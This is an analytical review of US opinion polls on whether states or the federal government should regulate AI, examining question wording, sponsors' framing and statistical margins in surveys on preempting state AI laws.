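This is the best evidence in these polls that voters oppose blocking state AI laws even when federal rules would replace them. However, only 1,529 people answered the first question and 1,468 the second, about a third fewer than had started the survey, and they had already read many questions about the partisan fight over the defence bill. Republicans also changed sides between the two questions, favouring letting states add their own rules by 44% to 40% in the second. The two questions offered nearly the same choice, so many Republicans probably had no settled view.

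AIPI offered a different compromise in an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, with a margin of error of ±4.2 points. AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives these results:

- 50% said states should be allowed to regulate AI until Congress passes federal legislation.
- 20% said states should be allowed to set their own AI regulations.
- 16% said states should not be allowed to regulate AI.
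- 14% were not sure.

AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) adds the first two answers together and concludes that 70% wanted states to keep some authority. A supporter of preemption could just as well add the first and third, and say that 66% chose an answer under which states would have to stop regulating AI either now or once Congress acts. Both totals include the 50% who chose the first answer. AIPI did not ask them whether state laws should continue alongside federal ones, the option that 53% had picked in Demand Progress' poll.

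AIPI also called preemption the weakest proposal it tested, but another option in the same poll had less support, with only 8% choosing no regulation of AI systems over safety requirements. The 16% who supported preemption rejected state regulation even as a temporary measure until Congress acts, which was roughly the position of the 2025 moratorium. Even among Republicans, only 20% took this position.

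None of these national polls described preemption limited to three years or to the development of AI models. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026), written for the Institute for Family Studies, has the nearest finding. In its survey of almost 6,200 Americans, which combined a national sample with samples from six states, 62% of voters nationally thought states should be free to regulate the use of AI in businesses and at home. Someone could hold that view and support the Obernolte–Trahan draft, which would have left that power with the states.

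### Unfamiliarity and the split within each party

Many respondents were also hearing of the moratorium for the first time. The Institute for Family Studies concluded that Americans strongly opposed the provision, but wrote that they had been unaware of it when the House passed it. People who had just learned of the idea had not heard the arguments for it, such as competition with China or the cost of complying with fifty sets of rules, so a campaign for preemption could have changed some of their answers.

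If every unsure respondent in the June 2025 poll had supported the moratorium, it would still have lost by 55% to 45%. Polls by three firms found opposition, whether the question mentioned a budget bill, a defence bill or no bill. Demand Progress and the Institute for Family Studies both opposed preemption, but they come from opposite ends of politics. YouGov's own list, which named no campaign group as its sponsor, produced much the same result.

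The table gives the percentage against blocking state laws, then the percentage for it. Two of the polls reported results by 2024 vote instead of party.

| Poll | All respondents | Republicans or Trump voters | Democrats or Harris voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, May 2025 | 56–18 | 55–21 (Republicans) | 63–12 (Democrats) |
| Common Sense Media, May 2025 | 59–25 | 50–31 (Republicans) | Not in the release |
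| Institute for Family Studies, June 2025 | 55–18 | 44–23 (Trump voters) | 65–14 (Harris voters) |
| Institute for Family Studies, November 2025 | 57–19 | 43–25 (Trump voters) | 70–14 (Harris voters) |
| Demand Progress, November 2025 | 52–35 | 47–41 (Republicans) | 57–30 (Democrats) |

The June figure for support among Trump voters comes from a chart by the Institute for Family Studies, which Journal of Cyber Policy (2025) reprinted. In every poll, more people on the Republican side opposed blocking state laws than supported it. The institute overstated this in November when it wrote of majorities "across parties", since the 43% of Trump voters who were opposed were only a plurality. In Demand Progress' poll, opposition led by 6 points among Republicans, which could be due to chance. The sample included roughly 750 Republicans, so sampling error could move that lead by 7 points in either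 direction.

Republican opposition also depended on how much Tavern told respondents about the parties. Later in the same survey, it explained that Republicans wanted preemption in the defence bill and Democrats did not, and gave each party's argument. Overall, 48% agreed more with the Democrats and 30% with the Republicans, almost the same lead as before. But among Republicans, 44% now sided with their own party and 32% with the Democrats. The two results are not strictly comparable because the later question also concerned the defence bill, but the party labels probably account for much of the change.

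## Which level of government voters want to regulate AI

When pollsters ask which level of government should regulate AI, about half of respondents choose the federal government and far fewer choose the states. The result depends heavily on which answers the poll offers. Someone who opposes a ban on state AI laws may still think the federal government should write the main rules, and some people who prefer federal rules do not want states to wait for them.

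### The best level in general

The Chamber of Commerce ended its August 2024 poll of likely California voters by asking whether policies for the safe and responsible development of AI were best addressed at the federal or state level. According to Rosenblatt, 51% chose federal, 25% chose state and 24% didn't know. Respondents had just read the Chamber's description of SB 1047, which mentioned fines for startups and orders from bureaucrats, and this probably made them less favorable to state regulation.

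That description may not have mattered much, because a neutral question later produced almost the same percentage for the federal government. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adult US citizens from 17 February to 20 March 2026. It asked whether the federal government or state governments should "take the lead" on regulating AI. In the topline, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose state governments and 33% were not sure.

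This poll is the best evidence on the general question. Its sample came mainly from an online panel that recruits members at random instead of accepting volunteers, and its margin of error of ±3.5 points accounts for weighting. It is only loosely comparable with the Chamber's poll, because it covered the whole country in 2026 and the Chamber's covered California in 2024. Californians may also have more confidence in their own state to regulate AI, which would explain why the state level did better in the Chamber's poll despite the loaded description.

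The Annenberg Public Policy Center's press release, *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), reports only the 52% who wanted the federal government to take the lead. Most of the other 48% were unsure, but readers could easily assume they wanted the states to lead. "Take the lead" also leaves a role for the states, so the 52% do not necessarily oppose state laws.

Party made little difference. Democrats preferred a federal lead by 57% to 15% and Republicans by 48% to 15%. Democrats held this preference even though 73% of them said in the same survey that Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Donald Trump. A poll in POLITICO's *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026) found slightly more support for federal rules among Trump voters, 59% of whom wanted the federal government to set the rules and 24% the states, compared with 51% and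 27% of Harris voters.

### When Congress has not acted

A voter can think a federal law would be best and still want California to pass its own in the meantime. Someone who prefers a federal law to a California law, and a California law to no law, will answer "federal" when asked which level is best. If Congress does nothing, the same person will support a California law.

The Chamber asked people only which level of government they would most like to regulate AI. The argument that California should wait depends on their second choice, because a voter would want the state to wait only if they preferred no law to a state law, or expected state laws to get in the way of a federal one.

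AIPI came closer to asking about the second choice in a September 2024 poll it wrote with Dean Ball. It reported that 47% of likely California voters thought the state should take the lead in regulating AI if Congress remained inactive. Another 34% thought only the federal government should regulate it, to avoid a patchwork of confusing state laws that would deter innovation. The remaining 19% or so chose neither.

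The Chamber had polled the same electorate, also online, a month earlier. If opinion did not change in between, at least 17% of likely voters (51 − 34) thought the federal level was best but did not want to leave AI regulation to the federal government alone. Some of them may have been unsure whether California should act, but they did not say it should wait. The Chamber's question therefore does not fully support the heading in its memo, that Californians wanted the federal government to set AI policy and "not California". There was also no federal law to choose instead when the legislature voted on SB 1047.

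Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who helped defeat the moratorium, took much the same position in the Senate. POLITICO quotes her as saying that until Congress passed a preemptive law, "we can't block states from standing in the gap". Half of respondents to AIPI's national poll of June 2026 would also have let states regulate AI until Congress passed a law, which made this the most popular position in the poll.

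The September result counts against the claim that Californians wanted their state to wait for Congress, but 47% is short of a majority, and AIPI asked respondents to suppose that Congress would stay inactive. Many Californians would probably have accepted that premise. In a Carnegie Endowment survey (2025), half thought the federal government was not doing enough to respond to the benefits and risks of AI. Public opinion doesn't determine whether California should have waited, or whether weapons proliferation is properly a federal responsibility, as OpenAI argued.

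In April 2026, the polling firm DHM Research asked 500 California adults to choose between state and national AI rules. *Californians Are Using AI at Work, But Still Doubt Its Payoff* (2026) reports that 42% wanted California to lead even if its rules diverged from federal standards, 38% wanted national rules to avoid a patchwork, and 20% were unsure.

The lead of 4 points is well within the margin of error. A lead is the difference between two percentages from the same sample, so its margin is larger than that of either percentage. For shares *a* and *b* in a random sample of *n* people, it is

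1.96 × √((*a* + *b* − (*a* − *b*)²) / *n*)

For a 42% to 38% split among 500 people, the margin of error on the lead is about ±8 points, before accounting for weighting. The same calculation gives about ±6 points for the September 2024 poll, using an effective sample size derived from its reported margin of error. That poll's 13-point lead was therefore larger than chance would usually produce.

The 9-point difference between the two leads is too small to show that Californians' support for state regulation had fallen by 2026, since chance alone could account for a difference of about 10 points (the square root of 6² + 8²). DHM's question also made it harder to side with the state, because respondents who did so had to accept rules that conflicted with federal ones. Respondents were about evenly divided on that choice, which is close to the one Californians would face if Congress passed a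 national standard.

AIPI's July 2024 poll, which seems to show much stronger support for state leadership, did not ask respondents to choose between state and federal regulation. In the questionnaire published by Future of Life Institute, one answer was that California should lead on regulating AI, which 57% chose, and the other was that it should avoid harsh regulations so that AI companies could thrive, which 16% chose. Neither answer fitted respondents who wanted a strict federal law, and many of them probably picked the one in favour of regulation.

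### One national policy or fifty state policies

The largest majorities for federal regulation come from polls that TechNet, a trade association of technology companies, commissioned from Morning Consult. The polling firm surveyed 2,065 registered voters online on 3 and 4 June 2025 and 1,978 from 22 to 24 November. Both times, the firm asked the main question near the middle of the survey and again at the end.

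Respondents to two TechNet polls had to choose twice between "a single national development policy around artificial intelligence" and "50 individual states mandating their own development policies". In the June poll, *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025), 71% chose the national policy the first time and 76% the second. In the November poll, *National Tracking Poll* (2025), the figures were 71% and 75%. Everyone else chose separate state policies.

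This is a forced-choice question, so respondents could not answer "both" or "don't know". In June, 22% of respondents had expressed no opinion on a statement praising a national standard just before they had to take a side on this question. Even if all of them chose the national policy, it would still have led by 49% to 29% without them, so the lack of a "don't know" option probably widened the national policy's lead but did not create it.

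The wording of the options matters more. Under the state option, all fifty states would write separate rules. That is the least attractive version of state regulation, and few people would choose it over a single set of rules on any subject. The national option did not specify what the policy would contain or whether it would cancel state laws already in force.

Between the two times they were asked in June, respondents answered nine other questions, nearly all of which favoured a national policy. They read that states had considered over 1,000 AI bills that year, and rated how worried they were that this "fragmented system" would help China. They were also asked whether fifty sets of laws would hurt small companies, which approach would create more jobs, and whether state authorities knew enough to deal with security. The case for state regulation was limited to one sentence, which said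 that federal regulation was too slow and that states should lead.

All this moved the result by only about 4 points, so most of the majority existed before respondents were given the arguments. In November the firm put twelve questions between the two askings, and the shift was again about 4 points. The change is probably real, since the same people answered both times, though Morning Consult told them before the second asking that people sometimes change their minds during a survey.

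Even the first time the question was asked, it was not entirely neutral, because it followed questions about competition with China and the statement praising a national standard. That statement was about America setting standards for the world in June and about clear rules for companies in November. The result was 71% in both months, so the exact argument seems to have made little difference. TechNet put the higher figure in the headline of its June release, *New Poll: 76% of Voters Prefer a Single National AI Development Policy*, although the 71% was the better measure.

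TechNet's summary also overstated a finding about security. In November, 68% of respondents agreed with a statement that state and local authorities "may not" have the necessary knowledge and "should not set national security standards" for AI. Hardly anyone thinks national security is a job for the states, but the summary dropped the word "national", turning the finding into a view that states should not set security standards at all.

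In June, 70% of voters in the same survey agreed with a statement that national standards were vital for companies operating in more than one state and could still leave states room to deal with their own residents' concerns. Since 76% chose the national policy at the end, at least 46% of the sample (76 + 70 − 100) did both. People tend to agree with such statements, and this one combined two claims, but it is hard to read the 76% as a vote to block state laws when so many of the same people expected states to keep a role.

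A Morning Consult poll for another client got a quite different result within a month. The firm surveyed 1,800 registered voters from 17 to 19 December for the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against preemption. In the Tech Oversight Project's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 57% said states should be able to pass AI laws to address local needs, 24% said states should be prohibited from doing so to spare companies a patchwork of state laws, and 18% were not sure.

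That question was also slanted. It told respondents that President Trump had signed an order restricting states from passing AI laws, which exaggerates what an executive order can do and would have put off his critics. But the same firm ran both polls, so differences in method are unlikely to explain much of the gap. If opinion was stable over those weeks, at least 28% of voters (71 + 57 − 100) would have chosen a single national policy in one survey and states' right to pass laws in the other.

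At the national level, more respondents wanted Congress than the president to decide on AI laws. In TechNet's November survey, 49% chose Congress, 17% the president and 14% someone else. Trump signed his order less than three weeks later.

### Both levels, or several candidates

Echelon Insights let respondents choose both levels of government in its May 2025 survey for Common Sense Media, which reported that 73% of voters wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI. A later Common Sense Media release, *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate*, describes them as wanting both to "play a role", which is a weaker claim. A person who wanted Congress to regulate how companies develop AI and states to regulate how people use it would fit either description.

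Morning Consult began its first TechNet survey less than two weeks after Echelon finished its own. In one survey, 73% of voters wanted both levels of government to regulate AI, and in the other, 71% chose one national policy over fifty state ones. If the two firms had interviewed the same people, at least 44% would have given both answers (73 + 71 − 100), give or take a few points for sampling error. Those answers can be consistent. A voter who wants a national law with state additions can choose "both" when a pollster offers it, and will probably choose the national policy when the only alternative is fifty separate ones.

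Demand Progress' November 2025 poll is a more direct check, because Tavern Research conducted it as TechNet's second survey was ending. When the alternative was a federal minimum that states could add to, 34% supported a single national standard, compared with TechNet's 71%. Democrats preferred the minimum by 61% to 24% and independents by 60% to 30%. The slant of the earlier questions and respondents dropping out during the survey are unlikely to explain a 37-point difference. Most of it probably comes from replacing "fifty state policies" with a more appealing alternative.

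Responses to broad statements about the states' powers are less informative. Mahoning Matters reported that 77% of respondents in Echelon's survey agreed that states should have the right to make laws about technology and that Congress should not take that right away. In TechNet's survey two weeks later, 63% agreed that no single state should decide how companies develop AI products for everyone else. A person could agree with both statements, but each sponsor could cite its own result as proof that the public was on its side.

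Answers split further when a poll offers more options. From 12 to 15 December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters, drawn at random from a national voter file, who should oversee AI. Balara (2025) reported in *Voters say go slow on AI development* that 28% chose the tech industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president, while about one in ten wanted no regulation. More voters chose state governments than Congress, but the two federal options, Congress and the president, together drew 35%.

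The table shows how the national results follow from the options. All figures are percentages, and TechNet's are from the first asking.

| Poll | Options | Federal | States | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, May 2025 | Included both levels | Not in the release | Not in the release | Both: 73 |
| TechNet, June 2025 | One national policy or fifty state ones | 71 | 29 | None offered |
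| Demand Progress, November 2025 | Single national standard, or federal minimum with state additions | 34 | None offered | Minimum with additions: 53; not sure: 13 |
| Balara, December 2025 | Tech industry, states, Congress, president or no regulation | 35 | 26 | Tech industry: 28; no regulation: about 10 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | Federal or state lead | 52 | 15 | Not sure: 33 |

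Fox News changed its question in May 2026 and asked 1,002 voters how much responsibility each body should have for regulating AI. According to Fox News (2026), 54% said the tech industry should have a great deal, 51% said the same of the federal government and 39% of state governments. The 39% for states can't be compared directly with the 26% in December, when respondents had to choose only one body. The three May figures add up to 144%, so at least 22% of voters said two or more of these bodies should have a great deal of responsibility.

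In the *Carnegie California AI Survey* (Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues, 2025), 67% of Californians thought making AI safe needed a nationwide effort by civil society, industry, government and universities. This does not necessarily mean they wanted federal law instead of state law. The survey also found that 77% agreed that "the government" should require companies to test their most advanced systems, but the statement did not specify which government.

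### Trust in each government

Voters can prefer federal rules in principle without trusting Congress to write good ones. In Echelon's May 2025 survey, 53% trusted state and local leaders more than lawmakers in Washington to regulate AI appropriately, while 15% trusted the federal lawmakers more. That is almost the reverse of Annenberg's result on who should lead. Part of the difference may come from the wording, since "lawmakers in Washington" is less flattering than "the federal government", and from the Echelon survey's many questions about children's safety and the moratorium.

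In California the gap in trust was much smaller. TechEquity, a group that campaigns for stricter regulation of technology companies, commissioned an online survey of 1,400 adults in the state in April and May 2025. *How Californians Feel About AI* (2025) reports that 35% trusted the state government to control AI and 59% did not, while 32% trusted the federal government and 64% did not. TechEquity describes this as a nine-point advantage for the state in net trust (trust minus distrust). Net scores make the gap look larger because they count both the state's higher trust and its lower distrust. On trust alone, the state led by 3 points, and a majority distrusted each government.

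A poll of 1,445 registered California voters had a similar result that summer. POLITICO conducted it with two research centres at the University of California, Berkeley, the Citrin Center and the Possibility Lab. As POLITICO reported in *California Republicans trust tech companies as much as Trump on AI* (2025), neither party, nor the state or federal government, was trusted by more than half of voters to regulate AI. But 59% of Republicans trusted the federal government, while Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to trust the state government.

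In this poll, each party's voters had more trust in the government their own party controlled. Democrats controlled California's government, while Republicans held the presidency and both chambers of Congress. Trust may therefore shift when control changes, even if voters' views on which level of government should regulate AI stay the same.
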